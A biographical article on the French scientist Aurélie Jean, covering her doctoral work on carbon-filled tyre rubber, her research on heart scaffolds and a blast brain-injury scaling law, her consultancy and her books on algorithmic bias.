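# Aurélie Jean: career from computational mechanics to algorithm consulting, books and a medical AI company

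## Training in France and a doctorate on tyre rubber, to 2009

Aurélie Jean, born in the early 1980s, is a French scientist and entrepreneur who trained in the computer simulation of materials and later became well known in France for explaining algorithms. She did research at two American universities, wrote software at Bloomberg, founded the consultancy In Silico Veritas in 2016 and co-founded INFRA, a company that applies artificial intelligence to women's preventive medicine. In 2025 she joined the board of the cosmetics group L'Oréal. Her career spans simulation from the laws of physics and prediction from data, two ways of computing that public debate about AI tends to conflate. Her doctorate on tyre rubber already involved both.

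Jean studied mathematics and physics at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris, now part of Sorbonne University, then mechanics at the École normale supérieure de Cachan, now ENS Paris-Saclay. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Étude d’un élastomère chargé, de la nanostructure au macro-comportement* (2009), she thanks her teachers at both places, and two physics professors, Lucile Julien and Jean-Pierre Chestier, for making her want to do research. She doesn't name her degrees there, so the subjects given here come from later biographical notes.

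Jean defended the thesis on 19 February 2009 at the École des Mines de Paris (Mines ParisTech), for a doctorate in materials science and engineering. The tyre maker Michelin funded the doctorate under a CIFRE contract, a French scheme in which a company pays for a doctoral student to do research with a public laboratory. Her supervisors were Dominique Jeulin, who taught her the mathematics of shapes and textures, and Samuel Forest, whom she credits with teaching her to write "sans blabla" (without waffle).

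### Computational mechanics and two kinds of model

Her field was computational mechanics (*mécanique numérique*), the use of mathematical models and computer programs to calculate how materials and structures deform, carry load and fail. In the equations for an elastic solid, forces balance at every point, stress is proportional to strain, and the surface either moves or carries load in some prescribed way. These equations can be solved by hand for a plain bar, but there is usually no formula for a complicated shape, so engineers use the finite element method. They divide the shape into many small, simple pieces, often tetrahedra, and assume that the displacement varies in a simple way inside each. This reduces the problem to a large set of linear equations, K·u = f, where f lists the applied forces, u the unknown displacements at the corners of the pieces, and K the stiffness of all the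 pieces together. The computer solves for u, then uses it to calculate the strains and stresses.

A model of this sort comes from physical laws. Its form is fixed in advance, and the user supplies only a few measured constants, such as the stiffness of rubber. The other sort starts from data. Someone proposes a description with adjustable parameters, and a program tunes them until the description reproduces the observations. Its authority comes from the fit, and outside the range of the data it may fail without warning. Jean's thesis has one of each: the equations of elasticity, and a statistical description of where the carbon sits in the rubber, with parameters fitted to microscope images. (In her later books she puts all such modelling under the word "algorithm".)

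### The industrial problem

A tyre contains about twenty specific materials, according to the French physics magazine *Reflets de la physique* (2008). They include filled elastomers, which are rubbers mixed with fine particles such as carbon black to make them stiffer and more resistant to wear. The properties of these rubbers depend on the amount of filler and on the length and speed of mixing, settings that Jean says manufacturers chose mainly empirically. An earlier Michelin-backed thesis, by G. Pécastaings, had measured how mixing changes the arrangement of the particles. Jean's task was to determine how that arrangement affects the properties of the finished rubber. She simplified the problem by leaving out silica, the other common filler, and by considering only small deformations, where rubber responds in proportion to the load.

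Tests at Michelin's technology centre at Ladoux showed that the arrangement of carbon black in rubber affects the rubber's stiffness. A rubber with 20% carbon black by volume had a shear stiffness of 4.4 megapascals (MPa) after five minutes of mixing. After ten minutes, its stiffness was 3.6 MPa because the carbon had spread more evenly.

Calculating the overall properties of a mixed material from the properties and arrangement of its parts is known as homogenisation. Its simplest tools ignore the arrangement and use only the proportions. The Voigt upper bound supposes that both materials stretch equally, as if they lay side by side. The Reuss lower bound supposes that both carry the same stress, as if they lay end to end. Take, purely as an illustration, rubber of stiffness 1 with 15% of a filler 10,000 times stiffer:

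- Voigt: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 10,000 ≈ 1,501
- Reuss: 1 ÷ (0.85/1 + 0.15/10,000) ≈ 1.18

The true stiffness lies somewhere between these two bounds, but the range is too wide to be useful for designing a tyre. Narrower bounds exist, such as the Hashin–Shtrikman bounds, which also assume that the material behaves the same way in every direction. Like the wider bounds, they give the same result whether the rubber is mixed for five minutes or ten. To capture the effect of mixing time, Jean had to simulate the arrangement of the particles.

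### From microscope images to a random model

Carbon black particles are roughly spherical, and in these rubbers they fuse into irregular clusters called aggregates. Michelin's staff used a diamond knife at very low temperature to cut slices about 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, then photographed them in a transmission electron microscope. Jean used a series of filters and thresholds to convert each grey image to black and white, separating carbon from rubber. She considered this step delicate because procedures that produce similar-looking images can yield quite different measurements. The knife had torn out some of the carbon, leaving pale patches that she counted as carbon.

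Jean, Jeulin and colleagues reported this part of the work in *A multiscale microstructure model of carbon black distribution in rubber* (*Journal of Microscopy*, 2011). They used about 40 images of each of two rubbers, which both contained 14% carbon black but had been mixed for different times. Carbon covered about 28% of the image area, twice its real share, because up to two particles can lie one behind the other in a slice of that thickness. Any model had to allow for this overlap.

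They described the pattern using the covariance, which is the probability that two points a distance h apart both fall on carbon. At h = 0 the covariance equals the fraction of carbon in the image. At large distances the two points become independent, so the covariance levels off at the square of that fraction. The distance at which it levels off is a characteristic length of the pattern, about 128 nanometres for the briefly mixed rubber and 96 for the other. They also used the equivalent measure for three points at the corners of a triangle, and a curve describing the gaps between aggregates.

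The model itself has three layers, all built in the same way. The program scatters points at random in a box and places a grain on each, and the grains may overlap. In the first layer the grains are spheres that mark zones of pure rubber, the exclusions. In the second they are elongated and mark the zones where aggregates can form, the inclusions. The third layer consists of the carbon particles, small spheres with a mean radius of 20 nanometres. The program then keeps only those particles whose centres lie inside an inclusion and outside every exclusion. The elongated shape came from Michelin's measurements of aggregate outlines, which were closer to ellipses than to circles. (Jean gives the number measured as 5,000 in the thesis, while the 2011 paper has about 1,000.)

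Four numbers were still unknown: the volume fraction of each of the three layers and the radius of the exclusions. A formula for a simpler, related model gave a first guess. The program then generated cubes of simulated rubber 1,500 nanometres wide, cut slices as thick as the real ones, flattened them into virtual micrographs and measured these in the same way as the photographs. It adjusted the four numbers and repeated the cycle until the curves agreed. For the briefly mixed rubber, Jean and colleagues give 50% for particles, 50% for inclusions and 46% for exclusions, with an exclusion radius of 56 nanometres. Multiplying the shares as a check gives 0.50 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.46) = 13.5%, close to the real 14%. In her thesis, Jean gives the same values for the rubber that was mixed longer, so one of the two documents probably has the labels swapped.

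### The percolation check

A good match to the curves used for fitting is weak evidence, so Jean chose to test another property, percolation, meaning whether the carbon particles form connected paths across a sample. Carbon conducts electricity and rubber does not, so such paths lower the sample's electrical resistance. At 14% carbon, the briefly mixed rubber had these paths but the longer-mixed rubber did not.

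Jean and colleagues simulated ten samples at each of several sizes and called a material percolating if more than half of them contained a connected path. The briefly mixed rubber percolated at every size. The other rubber percolated only up to about 700 nanometres, roughly the size of its largest aggregates. Both results agree with the resistance measurements.

The check is less independent than it appears in the paper, though. Jean recounts in her thesis that when she first fitted the model to the longer-mixed rubber, with all four parameters free, nearly half the samples percolated even at 3,000 nanometres. She then fixed two of the parameters by hand, at 50% each, and the share that percolated fell to about 20%. So the percolation data helped her choose the model that they were later used to validate. The model did poorly on a finer test, of connections through very thin slices, because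 the simulated carbon was too well connected. Deleting enough particles to correct this removed far too much carbon. Jean suspected that cutting had disturbed the thinnest real slices, and she relied on the large-scale test.

### Meshing and parallel computation

Jean next turned the artificial rubber into finite elements. Design software could not handle more than about ten overlapping spheres, so she used "marching cubes", a technique from three-dimensional imaging that goes through a stack of images cell by cell and places small polygons wherever carbon meets rubber. After repairing and smoothing this surface, she used another program to fill the volume with tetrahedra. Meshing a cube 1,000 nanometres wide, with some 5,000 particles, took about five hours and produced 2 million nodes and 13 million elements.

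No single processor could solve a problem of that size. Jean used a method called FETI (finite element tearing and interconnecting), which cuts the mesh into blocks, solves each one separately and then repeatedly adjusts the forces on the shared faces until the blocks fit together without gaps. The carbon was more than 25,000 times stiffer than the rubber (80,000 MPa against 3 in simple tension) and formed a very tangled network, both of which slow the method down or stop it from converging. Rubber also hardly changes volume under load, which makes simple tetrahedral elements artificially stiff. Jean therefore made the simulated rubber slightly more compressible, after checking on a small sample that this barely altered its shear stiffness.

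### Computed and measured properties

Homogenisation needs a representative volume element, the smallest sample large enough to stand for the whole material when calculating a given property. One way to check whether a sample is large enough is to load it first by prescribing the movement of its faces, then by prescribing the forces on them. Prescribing movement overestimates stiffness and prescribing forces underestimates it, but the gap closes as the sample grows. Jean did this for the longer-mixed rubber with 14% carbon at three sizes, using only two random samples of each because every calculation was so computationally demanding. The table compares her results for the largest cubes with the bounds. The Voigt and Reuss values follow from the constants she gives for carbon and rubber.

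| Shear stiffness, longer-mixed rubber, 14% carbon black | MPa |
|---|---|
| Reuss lower bound | about 1.16 |
| Hashin–Shtrikman lower bound | 1.41 |
| Measured by Michelin | 1.80 |
| Finite elements, forces prescribed | about 2.7 |
| Finite elements, movement prescribed | about 180 |
| Voigt upper bound | about 4,300 |

The two finite element results are far apart, so the samples were still too small by this standard. Jean took the lower result as her estimate because it had stopped changing much with sample size. It is 50% above the measured value, even though the calculation should have erred on the low side. The Hashin–Shtrikman lower bound, which takes a line of algebra, was closer to the measurement. Her statistical estimate of the representative volume for stiffness was a cube 998 nanometres wide, almost exactly the size of her largest cube, and she advised caution about it.

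The conductivity results are harder to judge because Michelin's instrument had reached the limit of its range, leaving no exact measurement to compare them with. The computed value was close to that of pure rubber when the current was prescribed, as expected for a material that does not percolate, but nearly eight orders of magnitude higher when the voltage was prescribed. The thesis still lists conductivity among the overestimated properties, but readers can check the size of the overestimate only for stiffness.

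François Willot and Jeulin repeated the stiffness calculation with a Fourier method, which works directly on three-dimensional images and needs no mesh. They also got values above the measured one, so the meshing is unlikely to have caused the discrepancy. Jean proposed two other explanations but tested neither. The model may pack particles into aggregates more tightly than they are packed in the real material, which would make the clusters too rigid. Alternatively, the calculation may be wrong to assume that the rubber bonds perfectly to the carbon, since real rubber may slip or detach at the surface.

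She defends the method by arguing that it can rank materials even when the absolute values are off. She computed 2.95 MPa for the briefly mixed rubber and 2.68 for the other, a difference she puts at 10.6%, and the measured difference was 11%. No bound based on proportions could have produced that difference. But the agreement is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on a single simulated sample of the briefly mixed rubber. That sample happened to contain 18% carbon, while the two it was compared with contained 13% and 14.9%. Extra carbon stiffens rubber whatever the mixing time, so it may account for some of the computed difference, perhaps most of it.

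Jean, Willot and colleagues (2011) published the stiffness calculations in a companion paper, *Large-scale computations of effective elastic properties of rubber with carbon black fillers*. Jean had named time-dependent behaviour, the way rubber relaxes under a steady load, as a next step. Jeulin, Willot and others later extended the random models to this behaviour in Figliuzzi, Jeulin and colleagues (2016), *Modelling the Microstructure and the Viscoelastic Behaviour of Carbon Black Filled Rubber*, using Fourier methods instead of finite elements. Jean had left the subject by then. The 2011 papers already give her address as Pennsylvania State University, where she had moved into medical research.

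## Research on heart tissue and brain injury in the United States, 2009 to 2016

Jean moved from rubber into medicine because of the job market. She finished her doctorate during the financial crisis, and in a podcast interview, BNP Paribas Personal Finance's *Transcription OTW*, she recalls that there were few jobs in the United States in 2009. A multidisciplinary team under George Engelmayr, at Pennsylvania State University, hired her to model heart muscle grown in the laboratory. She says she would never have thought of working in health. (The transcript turns Engelmayr's name into "Georges Ingold Mayer".)

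In Numeum's *Aurélie Jean, expert interview* (2017), Jean dates the Penn State post to 2009–2011 and her next one, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to 2011–2016. Saïd Business School's short profile, *Aurélie Jean*, gives the same seven years for the two universities combined. In *Aurélie Jean*, on the American careers site Roadtrip Nation, she describes herself as a postdoctoral associate at MIT, where she worked at the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies. The Roadtrip Nation profile also lists an MIT doctorate in bioinformatics, which is almost certainly a mistake for the postdoctoral post, since her doctorate came from Mines ParisTech.

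### Heart muscle on a honeycomb

A heart attack kills muscle that the heart can barely replace. Researchers in Engelmayr's field, cardiac tissue engineering, aim to grow new muscle in the laboratory to replace the dead tissue. The cells need a scaffold, a porous support they attach to while they multiply and mature, according to *Advancements in tissue engineering for cardiovascular health*.

The scaffold also has to stretch in the right way, because heart cells respond to pulling. *Mechanical Considerations of Electrospun Scaffolds for Myocardial Tissue and Regenerative Engineering* describes an experiment in which researchers stretched heart cells on a silk scaffold by 10%, once a second. When they pulled in the direction the cells lay, the cells lined up and formed sarcomeres, the units that contract, and gap junctions, the channels that carry electrical signals between cells. Pulling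 at right angles to the cells did not have these effects.

Heart muscle consists of fibres, so its stiffness depends on the direction of the pull, whereas a plain sheet of polymer is equally stiff in every direction in its plane. Engelmayr and colleagues measured the stiffness of rat hearts, then made scaffolds from poly(glycerol sebacate), a soft, rubbery polymer, in a honeycomb pattern with walls folded like an accordion. This pattern made the stiffness depend on direction, because the walls unfold easily when pulled one way but have to stretch when they lie closer to the line of pull. According to *Mechanical Characterization of 3D-Printed Patterned Membranes for Cardiac Tissue Engineering*, the scaffolds had a stiffness of 195 kilopascals (kPa) in one direction and 57 kPa in the other, a ratio of about 3.4. Changing the polymer's curing temperature altered both the stiffness and the ratio.

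In her thesis, Jean had studied how the arrangement of carbon in rubber affects its stiffness. The heart project involved a similar question about the arrangement of walls and holes in the honeycomb. An engineer can choose that arrangement, unlike the position of each carbon particle, and can therefore use calculations to compare designs before anyone makes them. Jean says the project needed heavy computation to understand how the muscle regenerates in the laboratory and to improve the odds of getting tissue fit for a patient. She says this was much faster than laboratory tests alone, but does not say by how much, and describes the work as still basic research.

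Later reviews support that caution. In a real heart wall, fibre angles vary around an average, and neighbouring layers work together. *Recent Advances in Tissue-Engineered Cardiac Scaffolds* (2023) notes that 3D printing tends to produce uniform lines or grids, and that engineers cannot yet reproduce the bonds between layers. Heart muscle is also non-linear, meaning its stiffness changes as it stretches. Two numbers such as 195 and 57 describe how stiffness depends on direction, but only over a narrow range of movement.

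### Why a mouse is a poor guide to a soldier

At MIT, Jean joined the group of Raúl Radovitzky, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, and began studying brain injury. She told Roadtrip Nation that she spent about 60% of her day using code to study the effects of trauma on human tissue. The US Army funded the blast research through the institute. *Mathematical Models of Blast-Induced TBI* (Gupta and Przekwas, 2013) cites an estimate that 320,000 American service members, a fifth of those deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan, may have suffered a traumatic brain injury. Most of these injuries were mild, which makes them hard to see on a scan.

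An explosion sends out a shock wave. As it passes, the air pressure jumps almost instantly to a peak, falls over a few milliseconds and dips below normal before recovering. The wave can injure the brain even if nothing strikes the head. According to Gupta and Przekwas, its energy might reach the brain by flexing the skull, jerking the head, entering through openings such as the eye sockets, or traveling up the blood vessels from the chest. Researchers cannot expose people to injurious blasts, so most of the evidence comes from animals, and they have to convert the pressures that injure a mouse or a pig into pressures that would injure a person.

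The usual conversion came from research on lungs. In the 1960s, Bowen and colleagues found that larger animals withstand longer blasts, and that the equivalent duration grows with the cube root of body mass:

t(human) = t(animal) × (human mass ÷ animal mass)^(1/3)

For a 70 kg person and a 32 g mouse, the cube root of the mass ratio is about 13, so one millisecond for the mouse corresponds to 13 for the person. The rule works well for lungs. Researchers then applied it to the brain, where it implies that a person should be tougher than a rabbit and far tougher than a mouse. But body mass doesn't reflect what surrounds the brain. A person's large brain has a thinner covering than a pig's, which sits inside a thick skull under a lot of flesh.

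### The scaling law

Radovitzky's group built a detailed computer model of the human head from medical images in 2010, and later built similar ones for animals. For *An Animal-to-Human Scaling Law for Blast-Induced Traumatic Brain Injury Risk Assessment*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, Jean led simulations that exposed model heads of a human, a pig and a mouse to blasts of different strengths and compared the pressures inside the brain. MIT News' *Modeling shockwaves through the brain* lists a rat instead of a mouse, but the brain in the model weighs 0.41 g, and a rat's weighs about 2 g.

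Rutter (2019), in *Pressure versus impulse graph for blast-induced traumatic brain injury*, sets out the resulting law and its constants. It starts with a number, η, that compares the brain with its covering:

η = c₁m₁ ÷ (c₂m₂ + c₃m₃)

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the masses of the brain, the skull and the surrounding flesh, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the speeds of sound in them (1,549, 2,295 and 1,778 metres per second). Multiplying mass by sound speed is the same as multiplying volume by acoustic impedance, which determines how much of a wave passes from one material into the next. A low η means the brain is small relative to the skull and flesh that shield it.

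The second formula converts the pressures:

pₕ = r·pₐ + (B ÷ A)·(1 − r)·P₀, where r = (ηₐ ÷ ηₕ)^α

In this formula, pₐ is the peak pressure of the incoming blast, measured above normal air pressure, that injures the animal, and pₕ is the equivalent for a person. ηₐ and ηₕ are the values of η for the two species, and P₀ is normal air pressure, about 101 kPa. The constants α = 0.48, A = 15.3 and B = 3.13 come from fitting the simulations. The formula follows if the peak pressure in the brain is proportional to η^α × (A·p ÷ P₀ − B), where p is the pressure outside. It comes from setting this expression for the animal equal to the one for the person and solving for pₕ.

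A 200 kPa blast that injures a mouse is equivalent to a blast of about 97 kPa for a person. The ratio of the η values is 0.126 ÷ 0.75 = 0.168, and raising it to the power 0.48 gives r = 0.425. The equivalent pressure is then 0.425 × 200 + 0.205 × 0.575 × 101 ≈ 97 kPa. The table repeats the calculation for a pig, using the masses that Rutter takes from the 2014 paper.

| Species | Brain (g) | Skull (g) | Flesh (g) | η | Human equivalent of 200 kPa |
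|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.41 | 0.74 | 1.88 | 0.126 | 97 kPa |
| Pig | 151 | 949 | 4,186 | 0.024 | 55 kPa |
| Human | 1,573 | 706 | 918 | 0.75 | 200 kPa |

The pig is the worse of the two animals as a stand-in for a person, although it is much closer in body mass. Its skull and flesh weigh 34 times as much as its brain, while in a person the two weights are nearly equal.

The group also applied the law to rabbit experiments by Rafaels and colleagues, who had worked out which blasts half the animals would survive. Scaling by mass gave a corresponding human pressure of 106% of the rabbit's. The new law gave 72%, making the human pressure lower than the rabbit's instead of higher.

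Jean later described the heart and brain projects as examples of what artificial intelligence can do for medicine. The brain work again combined the two kinds of model that her thesis distinguishes. The simulated heads follow equations from physics, and the scaling law is a curve fitted to the simulation results.

### How well the law has held up

The fit shows that the formula summarises the simulations, but the 2014 paper could not test whether it predicts injuries in people. The formula assumes that the same peak pressure inside the brain injures every species, and that sound travels at the same speed in mouse and human tissues. Its exponent α is based on only three heads. The rabbit data concerned death, while Radovitzky told MIT News that the group was focusing on mild injury. He suggested applying the formula to victims of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, because doctors had a map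 of where each of them stood. That would have produced estimates of risk, but testing the formula would have required comparing those estimates with diagnoses.

With Rutter's constants, the formula gives equal human and animal values at about 21 kPa. Below that pressure, it implies that people are more resistant to blasts than mice. Nothing in the argument about shielding predicts this reversal, so it is probably a side effect of fitting a straight line to stronger blasts.

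Rutter used the law to pool 258 data points from mice, rats, goats and pigs into one chart of human injury. Her threshold for mild injury was 17.7 kPa, which is inside the range where the law reverses. She chose the law over mass scaling because it accounts for the structure of the head and gives lower, more cautious thresholds. Caution is sensible when setting a safety limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is correct. The law converts only pressure, so Rutter had to convert the duration of each blast with the old body-mass rule.

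The general finding that people are more vulnerable than their size suggests has better support than the formula itself. Sundaramurthy's dissertation *Understanding the Effects of Blast Wave on the Intracranial Pressure* (2014) used simulations and pressures measured inside the heads of rats and human cadavers, and also predicted that the same blast produces a higher pressure in a human brain than in a rat's. Du, Zhang and colleagues combined animal experiments with head models in *Unveiling human vulnerability and a new interspecies scaling law for brain injury* (2024) and again found humans unusually vulnerable. However, they proposed a new law, so the 2014 formula had not settled how to scale brain injury between species.

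Much of the remaining disagreement is about how a blast injures the brain. *The Complexity of Biomechanics Causing Primary Blast-Induced Traumatic Brain Injury* (2015) points out that the lung rule drew on a wide range of species and sizes, with no need to extrapolate to humans, and that nobody had established an equivalent for the brain. Scaling by η is reasonable if the injury comes from a pressure wave through the skull, but body mass may be the better guide if the injury starts in the chest.

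In *Protective Performance of Helmets and Goggles in Mitigating Brain Biomechanical Response*, Yu and Ghajari (2022) simulated three blasts from three directions on a bare head, a head in a combat helmet, and a head in a helmet and goggles. The helmet cut the peak pressure in the brain by 24–57%, but it did almost nothing to prevent cavitation, the formation and violent collapse of bubbles in the fluid around the brain, and it increased the strain in the brain tissue. The helmet therefore protects the wearer well if judged by pressure, the quantity behind the 2014 law, but makes things worse if judged by strain. Yu and Ghajari write that it remains unclear which of these responses causes the injury.

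In the same year, *A biomechanical-based approach to scale blast-induced molecular changes in the brain* still described the field as lacking a valid way to apply animal findings to people. Some researchers now try to avoid that conversion. *Shockwaves in a Dish* (2026), from PCRM, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, reports that scientists at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory have exposed brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from human stem cells, to repeated blast waves. Radovitzky had hoped in 2014 that simulation would reduce and perhaps eventually eliminate experiments on animals. Organoids are another way to pursue that goal, but they have no skull, so they can't show how much of a blast reaches the brain.

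### The simulation code

Jean also wrote more general software at MIT. She told Numeum in 2017 that she and two colleagues had spent two years developing their own program for solving problems in the mechanics of materials, and that a US Army research laboratory was using it. She did not name the program or the laboratory.

The claim is plausible. The Army paid for the group's blast research, and James Q. Zheng, chief scientist of its programme for soldiers' protective equipment, co-authored the 2014 paper. MIT News describes Radovitzky's group as working with Army colleagues on better helmets, but its account does not mention Army staff running MIT's code themselves, so that part relies on Jean's own account.

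## Bloomberg, In Silico Veritas and books on algorithms, from 2016

Jean left MIT in 2016 for Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, and spent two years in New York as a senior software developer. Saïd Business School lists her teams as equity, which deals with company shares, and key insights. In October 2017 she told Numeum that market finance was still an unknown field to her. There is little evidence of what she built at Bloomberg. Numerico (2021), reviewing Jean's first book in *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere*, mentions algorithmic stock market forecasts, a detail presumably taken from the book.

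Jean founded In Silico Veritas in August 2016, according to the company-profile site TheOrg. The name plays on "in vino veritas" and *in silico*, the scientific term for work done by computer simulation. The company offers consulting and software development in data, algorithms and simulation. Jean also kept her job at Bloomberg for about the first two years, until 2018.

Neither Saïd Business School nor Mines Paris – PSL's *Interview with Aurélie Jean* (2024) names a client, a finished project or an employee of the company. The company may still have done work, since consultants often keep their clients confidential, but outsiders can't judge that work the way they can judge her thesis or the blast research.

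Women's Forum's *Aurelie Jean* lists her as an adviser to Boston Consulting Group and to Altermind, a Paris consultancy, and as a mentor at NASA's Frontier Development Lab. Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers, also mentions the Boston Consulting Group role. Neither source gives dates or describes what she advised on.

She teaches mostly working managers. Saïd Business School says she taught mainly at MIT, and ESCP's *Investigating algorithmic bias in tech with Aurélie Jean & Amélia Matar* (2021) lists her subject at ESCP as algorithms and bias. Bologna Business School's *Aurelie Jean* lists two courses, one on using machine learning in marketing, finance, operations and customer service, and one on the ethics and regulation of AI in business. She is also a visiting research fellow at Hult International Business School, where she works on the governance of algorithms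 under Mark Esposito, her co-author on several articles.

### From programmer to public explainer

In *Membres d'honneur 2020* (Jean, 2020), Jean recalls that she began explaining computing to the public while studying brain injury. By 2017 she had a more personal reason, telling Numeum that she had found no female role models in programming and wanted to be one for younger women. She had recently spoken to middle-school girls in Kansas and was saddened to learn that girls there were giving up science in high school because they thought boys disliked it. She also hoped that everyone would one day be able to code, as they might speak a second language.

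The philosopher Gaspard Koenig suggested that she write a book, which came out in 2019. That September, *Forbes France* put her on its list of forty influential Frenchwomen. She contributed to the weekly *Le Point*, to *Elle International* and to the radio station Europe 1, and later wrote columns for the newspapers *Les Echos* and *Le Figaro*. The only evidence for the *Le Figaro* column is a single line on TheOrg.

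In 2020 the Société informatique de France, the French learned society for computing, made Jean an honorary member alongside Gérard Berry, Monique Chabre-Peccoud and Claude Girault. In her statement of thanks, she said that choosing someone with a doctorate in mechanics was a sign that computing belongs to every discipline. She argued that scientists need "analogical" as well as logical thinking to carry a model from one field to another. Her own move from rubber to heart tissue is an example. She also argued that understanding some computing makes people freer in their dealings with technology and with those who talk about it.

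In their speaker biographies, Saïd Business School, Women's Forum and Project Syndicate describe her as an outside collaborator of France's education ministry. The role probably lasted until about 2021, since the Saïd biography mentions a company she co-founded that year. These biographies are the only sources for the role, and none gives its start date, whom she worked with or what she did.

### The books

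Her first book, *De l'autre côté de la machine*, is part memoir and part introduction to algorithms. The title comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, and Jean compares the computer to Alice's mirror because a scientist steps into a simulated world to learn about the real one. She mainly argues that people fear algorithms because they don't understand them. She blames films such as *Terminator* and words such as "learn", "decide" and "listen", which make programs sound like people. She writes that an algorithm has no consciousness or autonomy and does only what someone programmed it to do, even when it "learns".

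The literary scholar Mistreanu, in *La femme et la machine. Aurélie Jean au pays des algorithmes*, admires the book but corrects some of its history. The moth behind the famous story of the first computer "bug" turned up in the Harvard Mark II in 1947, not in 1945. And Jean, who complains that her first computing course mentioned no women, refers to the women who programmed the wartime ENIAC computer without naming them, and counts five where there were six. (Jean admits to another mistake herself: she once thought that "algorithm" was a Greek word. It comes from the name of the ninth-century Persian mathematician al-Khwarizmi.)

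*L'apprentissage fait la force* followed in 2020 and, according to Mistreanu, continued the effort to teach readers to ask realistic questions about technology. *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021) deals with law and the courts. Jean also wrote *Algorithmes, bientôt maîtres du monde ?* (2023), a 28-page booklet for young readers, and *Les Algorithmes* (2024), a short introduction in the *Que sais-je ?* series.

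*Le code a changé* deals with love, friendship and self-image. Jean described the book's central mechanism in her interview with BNP Paribas Personal Finance. On a network such as Instagram, a photograph of a face tends to attract more likes than a landscape. The recommendation program shows popular posts to more people, who add more likes, so users learn to put themselves on display. Jean thinks this loop encourages exaggerated narcissism and makes other people look more perfect than they are, which can feed desire and damage the viewer's self-confidence. She adds that platforms build the algorithms this way because they earn money from attention, and that companies could design them differently.

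She also asserts that people mix less across class, religion and ethnicity on social networks and dating apps than elsewhere, but she gave no figures in the interview. This would be hard to show, because people choose friends and partners like themselves even without an algorithm, and a study would have to separate the algorithm's effect from that preference.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs credits her with three non-fiction best-sellers and a science-fiction novel, without giving sales figures or the novel's title.

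| Book | Meaning of the title | Publisher and date |
|---|---|---|
| *De l'autre côté de la machine* | On the other side of the machine | L'Observatoire, 2019 |
| *L'apprentissage fait la force* | Learning makes us strong | L'Observatoire, 2020 |
| *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* | Do algorithms make the law? | L'Observatoire, autumn 2021 |
| *Algorithmes, bientôt maîtres du monde ?* | Algorithms, soon masters of the world? | La Martinière Jeunesse, 2023 |
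| *Le code a changé* | The code has changed | On sale by November 2024 |
| *Les Algorithmes* | Algorithms | Que sais-je ?, October 2024 |

Le Livre de Poche published a paperback edition of the first book, *De l'autre côté de la machine*, in 2020, and Neri Pozza published an Italian translation.

### How bias enters an algorithm

Jean starts from the fact that every model simplifies. Whoever builds one has to decide what to include and how to express it mathematically, and Jean calls the results of these decisions biases. Numerico describes Jean's scheme as dividing biases into explicit ones, which the programmer adopts knowingly, and implicit ones, which are hidden in the code or the training data. More can arise when people interpret the output.

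"Bias" has a very broad meaning here. By this definition, Jean's doctorate contained several biases: she left out silica, considered only small deformations and chose the lower of two computed results as her estimate. This broad meaning helps to explain her claim that biases are unavoidable but, once recognised, are the best thing that can happen to a scientist. Syntec Numérique's *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2020), a favourable review from the French digital industry's trade body, singles out this claim as convincing. The claim is reasonable for simplifications, because recognising them helps the modeller see where a result stops being reliable. It is much less comforting when an algorithm treats one group of people worse than another, which is what "algorithmic bias" usually means in public debate.

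She told BNP Paribas Personal Finance about a case of the second sort. Doctors had studied the symptoms of heart attacks mainly in men, and assumed that women's were the same. Men tend to feel pain in the chest and left arm, she said, while women tend to have pain in the jaw and nausea. Hospitals therefore missed heart attacks in women, and some women never went to hospital because they didn't recognise what was happening. (Her contrast is too sharp. Chest pain is the most common symptom in women as well, though they more often have others with it.)

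Jean tells this story about medical knowledge without mentioning computers, but a hypothetical example shows how the bias would reach a computer through medical records. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive at emergency departments, and 100 of each are having a heart attack. Doctors looking for the classic male symptoms recognise 90 of the men's heart attacks and 60 of the women's. The records then show 150 heart attacks instead of 200, and women appear a third less likely than men to have one.

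A developer then fits a program to those records. Even if the program reproduces them perfectly, it misses 10 men and 40 women. Its measured accuracy is still 100%, because the developer checks it against the same records, which leave those patients out. This bias comes from the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

The developer can add to the problem through design, for example by giving the program chest and arm pain as inputs but leaving out nausea and jaw pain. Correcting the records would then only partly help, because the program couldn't tell some of the sick women from the healthy ones. Finally, bias can come from how the program is used. Its score predicts what earlier doctors would have written down, but a nurse may read a low score as proof that the patient is well and send her home. The records used for the next round of training then list her as another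 woman without a heart attack.

Jean's usual remedies are awareness, testing and more varied teams. She told ESCP that everyone has cognitive biases that depend on their background, and that people transfer these biases to what they build. She said that technology should therefore be built "for everyone, by everyone". A more varied team might well have asked about women's symptoms, but it would still have had the same faulty records. Only a better source of diagnoses, such as a blood test for every patient, could show the team what was missing.

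Numerico agrees that programmers put their prejudices into code and that Jean is well aware of the risks. But she thinks Jean hesitates over the limits of the tools themselves, and at times takes refuge in a refined form of "technological solutionism", the belief that better technology can fix social problems. Numerico argues that complex automated systems are rigid and opaque by nature. In her view, a program can't find an optimal answer where people's interests conflict, so handing over the decision is a bad strategy even when the programmers are ethical and well informed. It also hides the power of whoever set the criteria. She is sceptical of diversity as a hiring policy for Silicon Valley, too, and instead stresses accepting other ways of thinking and paying attention to each person's circumstances.

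Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the heart attack example, because a test can settle whether the patient is having one. Numerico's examples include insurance premiums and parole. Better data can improve a forecast of who will reoffend, but it can't settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. Jean does not appear to have replied to the review, but her views on the courts, published seven months later, partly match Numerico's position.

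### What the law should regulate

Jean's central legal claim is that an algorithm can't be regulated, because often nobody can fully evaluate it, but that its development, testing and use can and should be. She made this claim to Preligens (2021), a French defence software company, after the publication of *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021). In the book, according to the publisher's summary, she proposes to "tame" algorithms through flexible laws that anticipate new techniques. She also calls for worldwide rules, according to a bookseller's notice.

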